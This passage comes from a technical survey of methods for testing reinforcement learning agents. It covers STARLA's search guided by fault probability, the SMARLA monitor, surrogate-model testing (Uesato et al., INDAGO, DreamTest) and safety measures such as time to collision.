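where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Take an agent with two actions and d = 1. A state with Q-values of 7.2 for left and 6.8 for right becomes (8, 7). So does a state with 7.9 and 6.1. A state with 7.2 and 7.3 becomes (8, 8), which is a different abstract state. With d = 10, all three become (1, 1).

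An episode then becomes a list of ones and zeros. If there are five abstract states and the episode passes through numbers 1, 3 and 4, the list is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The list doesn't include the order of the visits or how many times the episode visited each state. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried keeping the order, but accuracy improved only slightly.

The classifier is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. If 80 trees out of 100 label an episode faulty, P(e) is 0.80 and f₂ is 0.20. The training data come from random runs of the finished agent and from episodes recorded during the agent's training, when it made more mistakes. Because early training episodes reflect a policy the agent no longer follows, STARLA samples episode i out of n with probability i / (1 + 2 + … + n). With 1,000 recorded episodes, the last is twice as likely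 to be sampled as the 500th.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the forest on Cart Pole, where the fault is leaving the track, and on Mountain Car, where the fault is crossing the left border. They trained it on 70 per cent of the episodes and measured its accuracy on the rest.

| d | Abstract states, Cart Pole | Accuracy | Abstract states, Mountain Car | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% | 256,826 | 79% |
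| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% | 160,142 | 88% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% | 59,169 | 99% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% | 19,019 | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% | 890 | 99% |
| 500 | not tested | – | 93 | 99% |
| 10,000 | not tested | – | 9 | 93% |

The lowest figures are no better than always guessing that an episode is fault-free. That guess would be right 65 per cent of the time in Cart Pole, where 733 of the 2,111 episodes were faulty, and 80 per cent of the time in Mountain Car, where 456 of the 2,260 were. If d is too small, hardly any two episodes share an abstract state and the forest has nothing to generalise from, while too large a d puts safe and dangerous states in the same abstract state. The researchers chose d = 1 for Cart Pole and d = 500 for Mountain Car.

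The forest received complete episodes. The list of ones and zeros covers every state up to the end, including the faulty state if there was one. An accuracy of 97 or 99 per cent therefore shows only that abstract states can identify a fault that has already happened. To guide a search, the forest must also give higher probabilities to safe episodes that came closer to a fault, such as drive D, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

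### How STARLA makes and selects episodes

The search starts from 1,500 random runs and lasts for at most ten generations. In each generation, crossover happens with a probability of 75 per cent:

1. STARLA picks an episode by tournament and chooses a random step in it.
2. It looks for another episode that passes through the same abstract state as that step.
3. It swaps the endings, which gives two new episodes. If no episode matches, it starts again with another parent.

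On the highway, crossover might join the calm opening of one drive to the last seconds of another, at a point where the agent's estimate of future reward was about the same in both. STARLA doesn't run the joined episodes during the search, because simulation takes a lot of computation. The forest can score them without a run, but it still needs a full list of states, unlike predictors that use only the configuration.

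Mutation picks a random step, alters the state slightly and lets the agent continue from there. In Cart Pole, the tool nudges the position, the speed or the angle of the pole. For a car with a camera, Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest changing the brightness or the weather, or adding small black rectangles to imitate dust on the lens. STARLA does run the mutated episodes, but there are only about 130 of them in a whole search.

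The selection method is the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA), an existing algorithm from software testing. MOSA gives the top rank to the best episode on each objective and then sorts the others, whereas many algorithms with several objectives look for a good spread of compromises. In the highway table, A comes first on return, D on fault probability and B on certainty, so all three survive. A fourth drive with a return of 0, an f₂ of 0.60 and an f₃ of 0.20 would be middling on all three objectives and rank below them. A dangerous drive can therefore stay in the population despite its high return. But drive A stays as well, because its slowness still puts it first on return.

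STARLA also archives every episode that passes the threshold for at least one objective. The thresholds were a return of 70 in Cart Pole and −180 in Mountain Car, a fault probability of 95 per cent, and a certainty of 0.04. A Cart Pole episode in which the pole falls at step 60 is archived because its return is below 70, even though it contains no functional fault.

At the end, STARLA runs the archived episodes to check which are real. It starts the simulator in each episode's starting state and compares the agent's actions with the recorded ones. If the agent picks a different action, STARLA shows it the recorded state instead of the actual one, and discards the episode if the action still differs.

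### Failures found with the same number of runs

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran STARLA 20 times on each task and compared it with random testing on the same budget of episodes. They counted the budget in two ways. The first leaves out the 1,500 initial random episodes, as if another company had supplied them with the agent. The second includes those episodes and counts any faults in them as found.

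| Task | Initial runs | Budget | STARLA | Random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The differences are too large to attribute to chance, with p-values far below 0.01 in every row. However, the two rows for each task aren't independent evidence, because they describe the same searches. The second row mostly adds the same number of random failures to both sides, so STARLA's lead in Cart Pole is nearly the same in each, at 578 failures in one row and 570 in the other.

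These agents perform poorly. Random testing found a fault in 33 per cent of Cart Pole runs and 13 per cent of Mountain Car runs, whereas the agents that Lin and colleagues tested failed about once in 440 to 1,800 runs. STARLA needs examples of faults to train the forest, and if an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, the 1,500 initial runs would contain one or two. Episodes from the agent's training could supply more, but many would be mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer faults in real agents, and found that the forest became less accurate in Cart Pole with fewer than 670 training episodes.

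The archive also contained many more candidates than failures. An average Cart Pole search produced 5,313 candidates for the final check, and at most 45 per cent of them were faults. An average Mountain Car search produced 2,809, of which at most 17 per cent were faults. If the forest had been 99 per cent accurate on these candidates, and most of them had qualified through a high fault probability, nearly all would have been faults. Either most qualified through return or certainty, or crossover produced episodes that the agent couldn't reproduce. The paper doesn't report how many candidates qualified through each criterion, which would show a tester how the search used its budget.

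Counting the budget in episodes also favours STARLA on tasks this fast. One search took 89 minutes in Cart Pole and 65 in Mountain Car. Lin and colleagues ran some 490 random Cart Pole tests in about 15 seconds, a rate that would allow well over 100,000 in 89 minutes. The two teams used different computers, but a 32 per cent gain can't make up for a difference that large. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing may do better when simulation takes little compute, and they intend STARLA for simulators with slow episodes.

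### Which objective produced the gain

The paper tests whether STARLA finds more faults than random testing, whether a classifier can recognise faulty episodes, and whether simple rules can describe them. None of its experiments removes one objective and runs the search again. The comparison with random testing doesn't isolate an objective either, because random testing also lacks crossover (joining episodes), mutation and state replacement. The gain could come from fault probability, return, certainty or crossover alone.

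Zolfagharian's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, presents the same experiments on the same two tasks, with the same three questions, and does not test the objectives separately. Such a test would be practical. STARLA could run with each objective alone, with each pair, and with parents picked at random, which makes seven new versions. Twenty runs of each would take about 208 hours in Cart Pole and 152 in Mountain Car, and the runs can go in parallel.

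The missing test matters more because neither task rewards speed or any other behaviour that causes the fault. In Mountain Car, a low return is even a sign of the fault. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on monitoring agents while they run, gives the reward for crossing the left border as −200. If STARLA's version used the same figure, every faulty episode had a return of −200 or lower, while every car that reached the goal in time scored above −200. The return threshold of −180 would then have admitted every fault, along with runs that timed out and a few slow successes, so return alone could have done most of what the fault probability was meant to do.

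Cart Pole is a better test because a low return doesn't show whether the cart left the track or the pole merely fell, and only f₂ is designed to separate these cases. The larger gain in Cart Pole would be consistent with f₂ having helped, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

### Joined episodes and replaced states

Crossover is valid only if the agent could pass from the first half of a joined episode to the second, which equal abstract states don't guarantee. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that two states can match without being the same physical situation, and they rely on the final run to catch the errors. They also assume that the agent takes the same action in all states that share an abstract state, which isn't always true. With d = 1, Q-values of 7.9 for left and 7.1 for right round up to (8, 8), and so do 7.2 for left and 7.3 for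 right, but the agent turns left in the first state and right in the second.

Replacing states is harder to defend. When the agent departs from the recorded episode, STARLA changes the agent's observation until the agent takes the recorded action. The researchers argue that real sensors are imprecise and that the replacements are close to the true states. As evidence, they report a cosine distance below 0.25 for 94 per cent of replacements in Cart Pole and 99 per cent in Mountain Car.

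Cosine distance compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. A Mountain Car state consists of a position and a speed, and the left border is at −1.2. Two stationary cars at −0.3 and −1.1 have a cosine distance of zero, although one is near the bottom of the valley and the other is almost at the border. The distance is also zero in Cart Pole if all four numbers double, which can move the cart to the edge of its range. A small cosine distance is therefore weak evidence that a replacement was realistic. Comparing positions and speeds directly, each on its own scale, would have been more convincing. The researchers also found that positions, speeds and angles varied little within the abstract states they examined. This is better evidence, but it covers only the states that appeared in their rules.

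A failure that needed a replaced state shows what the agent does when its observations are wrong, so Zolfagharian and colleagues' objection to adversarial attacks applies to it too. Random testing didn't have the advantage of replaced states. The researchers describe the replacements as infrequent but don't report how many of the 2,367 Cart Pole failures depended on one.

Crossover may also lead STARLA to count one fault many times. Suppose a cart drifts off the track in the last 30 steps of an episode. If STARLA attaches that ending to five different openings and all five combined episodes can be executed, it records five more failures. A developer repairing the agent learns little from these copies. Random runs can also repeat a fault, but each run reaches it independently. The failure totals don't show how many different faults either method found.

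### What the Q-values leave out

The fault probability depends partly on reward, because its features are abstract states derived from Q-values, which estimate future reward. If the reward doesn't cover a requirement, the Q-values may not reflect it either.

In the stop sign example, a car drives through a stop sign in one episode and through an ordinary junction at the same speed in another. If the reward depends only on arrival time, the agent expects the same future reward in both places, so the two places share an abstract state. The forest then receives the same features from the faulty episode and the faultless one, and no amount of training data will teach it to tell them apart unless the drives also differ in some way that affects the reward.

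In both of STARLA's tasks, the fault ends the episode. This changes the remaining reward, and therefore the Q-values before the fault, which gives the random forest a signal to detect. A classifier that took positions, speeds and road signs as input wouldn't depend on the fault changing the Q-values, but it would have to process far more data, which is why STARLA uses Q-values.

The Mountain Car table also suggests that the Q-values were inaccurate. Under the −200 border reward, returns lie between roughly −400 and 0. These all become 0 when divided by 500 and rounded up, so accurate Q-values would have produced a single abstract state, but the researchers found 93. The agent's estimates must have ranged far beyond any return it could collect, unless it trained on a different reward scale. The forest still classified 99 per cent of episodes correctly, so inaccurate Q-values can be useful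 features. But a tester can't choose d from the size of the rewards and has to try many values for each agent. For SMARLA's agents on the same tasks, the best values were 0.11 and 5 instead of 1 and 500.

The forest also has no features for abstract states that were absent from its training data, so they don't affect its predictions, even though unfamiliar situations are a likely place for undiscovered faults. When the Mountain Car agent ran again, it entered an average of eight such states, compared with 93 in the training data. In Cart Pole, there were 209 new states, compared with 1,035 in the training data.

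The method also doesn't work for many agents. It requires a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't apply to an agent that outputs a steering angle or the force on a joint unless someone divides the range into steps. It also requires a Q-value for each action, and many agents learn a policy directly and have no such values. Zolfagharian and colleagues present STARLA as suitable for a tester who has the training data but can't look inside the agent, but this tester would still need the agent's Q-values as well as its actions.

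### Rules that describe the faults

After a search, Zolfagharian and colleagues train decision trees on the results to explain when the agent fails. Each path through a tree is a rule based on which abstract states an episode contains. One rule for Cart Pole predicts a fault if the episode contains states 12 and 23 but not state 5.

To interpret the rule, they looked up the cart positions and pole angles behind each state number. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right-hand border and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent has to push the cart further right to catch the pole, and the cart leaves the track. In state 5, the cart is right of the centre but still has room to move, and the pole is nearly upright, so the agent can usually recover. A developer could use this to train the agent to start recovering earlier.

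The rules appear very accurate. In Cart Pole, the median precision (the share of predicted faults that were real) was 98.75 per cent, and the median recall (the share of real faults that the rules caught) was 98.9 per cent. In Mountain Car, median precision was 96.25 per cent and median recall was 93 per cent.

These figures are hard to interpret because all the faulty episodes came from STARLA and all the safe ones from random runs. A tree could score well by recognising traces of crossover instead of signs of danger. The same endings may also have appeared in both the training and the test data, which would make the test easier. Testing the rules on faulty and safe episodes from new random runs would rule out both problems. The Cart Pole rule does make physical sense, so the trees learned at least something about the task.

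### The same forest as a warning system

SMARLA (Safety Monitoring Approach for Reinforcement Learning Agents) gives better evidence about whether faults can be predicted, because it has to recognise a fault before it happens. It uses the same abstract states and a random forest, but updates the fault probability at every step of a running episode. A car could use this warning to brake or hand control to a driver.

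The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 0.5. The interval is the average of the trees' predictions, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of those predictions divided by the square root of the number of trees. With 100 trees, an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the upper end is 0.509, so the monitor would raise an alarm even though the average is below 0.5.

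Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest only on random runs and tested it on 1,000 new episodes per task. They also added a highway task, in which a car with five possible actions earns a reward for speed.

| Task | Faults predicted | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left before the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41 | 105 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
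| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

The first two rows answer part of the objection to STARLA's accuracy figures. The forest detected these faults long before the end of the episode, so abstract states contain early signs of danger. The highway result is much weaker. The monitor missed 19 collisions and raised almost as many false alarms as there were collisions. Counting how often each abstract state occurred, rather than only whether it occurred, improved the predictions late in a drive but increased the false alarms to 67.

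One highway episode comes close to the case that f₂ is meant to handle. The car moves into the right-hand lane, speeds up and approaches a slower vehicle. The predicted probability begins to rise at step 12 and passes 50 per cent at step 14, shortly before the collision. A search guided by this probability would have favoured the episode while the car was still fast and undamaged. The researchers picked this single example to illustrate the method and ran no search with it.

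The reward in this highway task also differs from that in the original highway example. The agent loses 10 points for a collision and gains 0.4 for a fast step and 0.1 for being in the right-hand lane, and the program then rescales the reward to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, as it is in HighwayEnv, a slow step in another lane earns 0.952 and a fast step in the right-hand lane earns 1. A slow, safe drive of 30 steps then has a return of 28.6. A fast car that crashes at step 29 has a return of 28.0, so a crashing car could beat the slow drive only if it crashed on the last step. The collisions that SMARLA predicted came at about step 7 on average, so those episodes had returns of around 6 or 7.

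Despite the bonus for speed, this agent earned nearly all its reward by staying on the road without a collision. Its crashes had very low returns, and its Q-values would be expected to fall as a crash approached. So neither paper tests the fault probability on a driving task in which the return stays high despite a collision.

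## Predicting failure before a test is run

STARLA, the tool from Zolfagharian and colleagues, predicts a fault from the states of an episode. A tester can also train a classifier to predict the outcome from the configuration alone, before the test runs. The classifier estimates P(fail | configuration), the probability that the agent fails when a test starts from that configuration. The search then looks for configurations with a high probability of failure instead of a low return.

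The classifier learns from earlier tests, which the oracle labels 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. In the highway example, drives C and E are both labeled 1, although one returned +95 and the other +20. The slow drive A is labeled 0 despite its return of −100, because the label does not depend on the return. A search with this objective therefore does not favor slow drives.

The labels alone can't rank passing tests, but a classifier can, because it compares each test with similar ones. Suppose a log contains 1,000 drives, with these made-up counts:

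| Gap to the lorry ahead at the start | Drives | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 m | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 30 to 60 m | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Under 30 m | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Drive D, the near miss, is labelled 0. But if it started 20 metres behind a lorry, its predicted probability of failure is 10 per cent, 40 times that of a drive that started 80 metres behind one. A neural network makes the same kind of comparison using dozens of numbers at once. The network is a surrogate model, since it can score a test in milliseconds without running the simulator.

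### Learning from weaker agents

A good agent fails so rarely that a classifier has almost no failures to learn from. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues dealt with this by using episodes from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. Their network received each episode's configuration and stage of training.

This works if early agents fail in similar ways to the finished one. In the simplest case, the failure probability is

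f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of configuration x and h(θ) is how prone the agent is to failure at stage θ. Suppose one configuration is four times as difficult as another. An early agent might fail on them 20 and 5 per cent of the time, and the finished agent 0.02 and 0.005 per cent of the time. The early agent produces 1,000 times as many failures to learn from, and the order of the two configurations is the same. A search only needs the order.

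Uesato and colleagues drew many configurations at random and ran the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. They repeated this with new draws so that the search wouldn't use every run on a single configuration whose predicted chance was too high. For the median racing-car agent, this method found a crash in 5 episodes on average, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the median humanoid, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Including the time to train the predictor, the method was 27 times faster than random testing on the car and 61 times faster on the humanoid.

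The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Counting failures among deliberately difficult tests would overstate the rate, so the method weights each failure. It accepts a random configuration for testing with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and weights any failure by the inverse of that acceptance probability. A configuration with a predicted failure probability of 0.04 has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, and one with a prediction of 0.0001 has a 1 per cent chance, so a failure on the second counts 20 times as much. The method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

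### INDAGO

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella introduced INDAGO, which searches for configurations with a high predicted failure probability instead of only drawing them at random:

1. Take the configuration and the pass or fail label of every training episode, and drop the earliest ones, because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere.
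2. Train a small neural network on the rest, with extra weight on the failures. If 20 episodes out of 1,000 failed, each failure has a weight of 25 and each pass about 0.5.
3. Start from random configurations or from logged failures.
4. Change the part of the configuration that affects the prediction most, such as the direction the car faces.
5. Keep the variants with higher predictions, and run the agent on the best configuration when the search time runs out.

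INDAGO uses either a genetic algorithm or hill climbing, which makes small changes to one configuration and moves to the best variant each time. The three tasks were Parking (reach a free space without hitting parked cars), Humanoid (walk without falling) and DonkeyCar (follow a track from camera images).

The classifiers were weak predictors of failure. On Parking, 24 per cent of the tests the classifier flagged were failures, and it flagged 17 per cent of all failures. The figures were 25 and 12 per cent on DonkeyCar, and 62 and 48 per cent on Humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella argue that an imperfect prediction is still useful if it guides the search towards failures. The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests.

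| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction among random draws | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from logged failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from random configurations | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm from logged failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The failures were valid tests of the agent. When Biagiola and Tonella continued training on the failing configurations, every agent learned to pass them.

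On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found eight times as many failures when it started from logged failures. On Parking, rerunning the logged failures without any search produced 31 failures, more than any version of INDAGO found there.

INDAGO-NEXUS adds a second objective to INDAGO's search, the difference between a new test and those already selected. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, count failures as distinct when the agent's movements fall into different clusters. On Parking, INDAGO-NEXUS found a median of 7 distinct failures, compared with INDAGO's 5, but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). On DonkeyCar it found 5.5 distinct failures, compared with INDAGO's 3, and on Humanoid both found 1.

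Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-NEXUS reached its first failure 18 to 67 per cent sooner. This result is harder to trust, because INDAGO's times barely varied. On Parking, the middle half of its 50 runs had times within 0.03 of each other, around a median of 150.53. The time to a first failure normally varies by chance from run to run, so a fixed time limit may have determined these figures.

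### How DreamTest scores a configuration

The predictors so far learn which configurations fail, but nothing about what happens between the start and the end of an episode. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops step by step. It learns from the observations, actions and rewards that the training log recorded at each step. Given a new configuration, it generates an episode without running the simulator or the real agent:

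1. Turn the configuration into a starting state. Part of this state is random, so one configuration can lead to several different episodes.
2. Predict the agent's next action, using a learned imitation of the agent.
3. Calculate the next state from the current state, the action and the configuration.
4. Predict the probability d that the episode ends at this step, and the probability y that it is a failure if it does.
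5. Repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

The prediction y needs the condition "if it does" because, in training, the model receives a pass or fail label only for the last step of an episode. DreamTest therefore weights each y by the probability that the episode ends at that step:

wₜ = (1 − d₁) × … × (1 − dₜ₋₁) × dₜ

score = the sum of wₜ × yₜ over all steps.

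If some probability of continuing remains after the last generated step, DreamTest adds it to that step's weight. Suppose a car is approaching a sharp bend, and the model generates three steps with these invented values:

| Step | Chance of still running before the step | d | Weight w | y | w × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.270 |
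| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.405 |

The 0.09 in the last row is the probability that the episode continues after step 3. The weights add up to 1, and the score for this episode is 0.695. If two more generated episodes from the same configuration scored 0.300 and 0.505, the configuration's score would be the average of all three, 0.50.

Simpler scores performed worse. On Parking, using the highest y from any step as the score cut the model's accuracy measure from 0.156 to 0.039. That y can come from a step where the episode is very unlikely to end, and the weights remove most of its influence.

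The model also predicts the reward at each step, but the score doesn't use it, so a generated drive that ends in a collision gets a high score even if it collected a large reward first. Reward can still affect the score indirectly, because the model is trained to predict rewards and failures from the same internal state. STARLA's classifier depends on reward more directly, through the Q-values.

### DreamTest's results

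Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five earlier surrogate models on Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the model flags more and more tests. Ranking the tests at random would give an area equal to the failure rate.

| Task | Failure rate | Best earlier surrogate | DreamTest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
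| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 97% |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 12% |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 | 39% |

The Humanoid gain wasn't statistically significant. On Parking, average precision doubled but only to about 12 per cent, though that is more than eight times the failure rate.

To check whether the generated episodes helped, Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but predicted failure directly from its representation of the configuration. On the labels in the training log, the area fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 on Parking. It barely changed on Humanoid, probably because the joints' starting position already largely determines whether the robot falls, whereas the outcome on a track depends on what the car does at each bend.

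In the second experiment, each method proposed 50 tests, and the researchers ran them in the simulator. They averaged the predictions of ten models of each type and counted only failures that weren't already in the training log.

| Task | DreamTest with its best search | Best other surrogate with its best search | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (genetic algorithm) | 29% | 0.019 |
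| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking random draws) | 17.6 (hill climbing) | 22% | 0.10 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 (ranking random draws) | 6.8 (ranking random draws) | 79% | 0.005 |

These gains are measured using the best search for each model, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. With the genetic algorithm on Parking, INDAGO's classifier found 11.2 new failures and DreamTest found 10.1. Ranking random draws is a reasonable default because DreamTest led on all three tasks with that search, although it found only 6.6 failures on Parking.

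MDPFuzz, which searches for low reward, found fewer than one new failure in 50 tests on both Parking and DonkeyCar. This is not a fair comparison between reward and failure probability, because MDPFuzz normally runs a thousand or more tests before it starts to mutate them, and DreamTest had learned from at least 5,000 logged episodes. A better experiment would use the same log and the same search for both objectives. DreamTest already predicts the reward at every step, so the experiment could rank the same configurations by predicted return and by predicted failure probability, then compare how many failures each ranking finds.

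The results also don't show whether DreamTest finds the failures that a search for low reward misses. In INDAGO's versions of these tasks, the agent loses a large amount of reward for hitting a parked car or leaving the track, so a search for low reward could find those failures too. Humanoid is a better test because its reward also depends on speed, and a fast robot that falls late may still have a high return. Sorting the failures by return would show how many had a high one, but the comparisons of INDAGO and DreamTest report only the number and variety of failures.

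### Labels from an unfinished agent

A label in a training log describes the agent as it was when the label was recorded, during training. Earlier evaluations of these surrogates used such labels as ground truth for the finished agent. Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the finished agent to see which labels were still correct.

| Task | Tests rerun | Fail became pass | Pass became fail | Failure rate |
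|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

On Parking, 91 labels changed, only 2 per cent of the total. But the log contained just under 120 failures among these tests, and about 60 per cent of them were out of date. The proportion was similar on Humanoid, where the overall failure rate hardly changed because almost as many passes became failures.

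Some of these changes are due to chance. Biagiola and Tonella found that the Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators don't always give the same result for the same configuration, so they ran each test ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. Xu and colleagues labelled each test from a single run.

The old labels overstated DreamTest's gains in accuracy, giving 111, 18 and 49 per cent instead of 97, 12 and 39, although it came first with either set. The new labels corrected only the evaluation, because all the surrogates were still trained on the old ones. A tester could rerun every logged failure before training a classifier, which on Parking would take only 132 runs. Finding the 20 passes that had become failures would take many more, because they are among thousands of tests that still pass.

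### Searches that replay known failures

A search that starts from logged failures may return one of them unchanged. When the agent fails again, the search appears to have found a new failure. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest with the genetic algorithm proposed 50 tests and found 36.8 failures on average, of which 33.0 were exact copies of logged failures and only 3.8 were new.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's accuracy contributed to this, because it identified the dangerous area around a known failure so precisely that the search stayed there. Ranking random draws does not start from a known failure, and it found 12.2 new failures with the same model.

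Replays may also have inflated INDAGO's results. Its genetic algorithm found 42 failures on DonkeyCar when it started from logged failures and 5 when it started from random configurations, but the count doesn't exclude copies of the logged failures. The 42 probably weren't all copies, though, because when Biagiola and Tonella clustered the search's failures together with the replayed ones, most clusters contained mainly one kind or the other.

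Rerunning known failures shows a developer which old problems remain, but it doesn't measure how well a search finds new ones. Excluding exact copies still leaves near copies in the count. Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as the same only if every number matches to four decimal places, so a failure in which the car starts very slightly further left counts as new. The genetic algorithm's 3.8 new DonkeyCar failures covered only 1.1 types of behaviour on average, while the 12.2 from ranking covered 4.8.

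### When the prediction fails

The classifier can only learn the requirements that the oracle checks. If the oracle checks only for collisions and the car drives through a stop sign without hitting anything, the episode is labelled 0, meaning no failure. After enough such episodes, the classifier learns that junctions with stop signs are safe and directs the search elsewhere. Adding the missing check and relabelling the log would fix this, but only if the log recorded what the car did. INDAGO's pairs of configuration and label don't include that information. The step-by-step records that DreamTest uses might be detailed enough to relabel.

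An oracle can also combine requirements that the tester wants to check separately. In Parking, a collision and a failure to park in time have the same label, so a high failure prediction may only mean that the car will not park in time. If the oracle detects only reward faults, as in AgentFuzz, the search again targets low reward.

Another problem is that the finished agent may fail in ways the earlier agents didn't, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't sufficient in that case. This weakness could matter most for failures that earn a high reward. Training makes badly rewarded behaviour rarer, so the failures in an early log are likely to be mostly ones that earn a low reward. A highway agent might first crash because it can't stay in its lane, and later because it has learned to drive far above 60 miles per hour. A classifier trained on the first kind of crash may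 rate an empty, straight road as safe, although the finished agent drives fastest there. None of these experiments tests for this weakness, but the 291 DonkeyCar passes that became failures show that a finished agent can fail where an earlier version passed.

Xu and colleagues tested unfamiliar configurations, such as parking spaces that never appeared as the goal in training. DreamTest scored 0.067 there and the best earlier surrogate 0.058, a difference that could be due to chance. On starting positions outside the training range, DreamTest scored 0.203 against 0.083. These tests changed where the agent started, which doesn't necessarily change how it fails. As a safeguard, a tester can make half the tests random. Uesato and colleagues propose a similar combination for estimating failure rates and point out that it takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

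The log may also contain too few failures to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella created this situation by training agents on easier versions of the tasks, which left 17 usable failures on Parking and 13 on DonkeyCar. Humanoid still had 318, but the finished agent had learned to handle nearly all of them. Hill climbing with a classifier, starting from random configurations, found 3 failures in 100 tests on each task, while random testing found at most 1.

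They then replaced the pass or fail label with a number that also distinguishes between passing episodes. For Humanoid, the number was how close the robot's height came to the limit that counts as a fall, and for DonkeyCar, it was how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. With these labels, the search found 12 failures on Humanoid and 10 on DonkeyCar. On Parking, the number was the length of the episode, and the search still found only 3. A long episode can mean that the car struggled to park, or only that it started far from its space.

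## Measuring how close the agent came to breaking a rule

Biagiola and Tonella's search improved when they replaced pass or fail labels with measurements such as the robot's height above the level that counts as a fall. A tester can also use such measurements directly, without training a classifier, by calculating how close the agent came to the limit a rule sets. The calculation doesn't include the agent's reward, so a fast drive that almost ends in a crash gets a bad safety score even if its return is high.

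### Distance and time to collision

The simplest measure is the minimum distance, the smallest gap between the car and anything else during the episode. It ignores speed, which time to collision takes into account. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces time to collision to work by Hayward in 1972. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of generated driving scenarios, calculates it for a car and the vehicle ahead:

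time to collision = gap between them / (speed of the car − speed of the vehicle ahead).

The formula applies only while the car is the faster of the two. An episode's score is the lowest value the formula gives during that episode. AgentDrive uses thresholds of 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event and 1.0 seconds for a near miss.

Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a lorry driving at 20. The car keeps its speed for two seconds, then slows by 5 metres per second every second until it matches the lorry's speed.

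| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3 s | 1.67 m/s² |
| 2 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3 s | 12.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 s | 1 m/s² |
| 4 s | 10 m | 0 | none | 0 |

The minimum distance is 10 metres, reached at the end. The minimum time to collision is 2 seconds, reached just as the car starts to brake. The last column shows the steady deceleration that would just avoid a crash, which equals the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. *AuthSim* (2025) lists this deceleration and time to collision among the traditional objectives for generating dangerous traffic scenarios.

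The measures can conflict. A car that follows a lorry at the same speed, 6 metres behind, has no defined time to collision, although it would probably hit the lorry if the lorry braked hard. In a traffic jam, a gap of 2 metres is harmless. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that adding vehicles can reduce the danger, because dense traffic moves slowly. A search for the smallest distance can therefore favour slow traffic, much as the search for low return did on the highway.

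### A rule turned into a number

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "always keep at least 5 metres away". An episode either satisfies this rule or breaks it. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) explains that this yes-or-no result doesn't suit hill climbing, and credits Fainekos and Pappas (2006) with introducing a numerical version called robustness.

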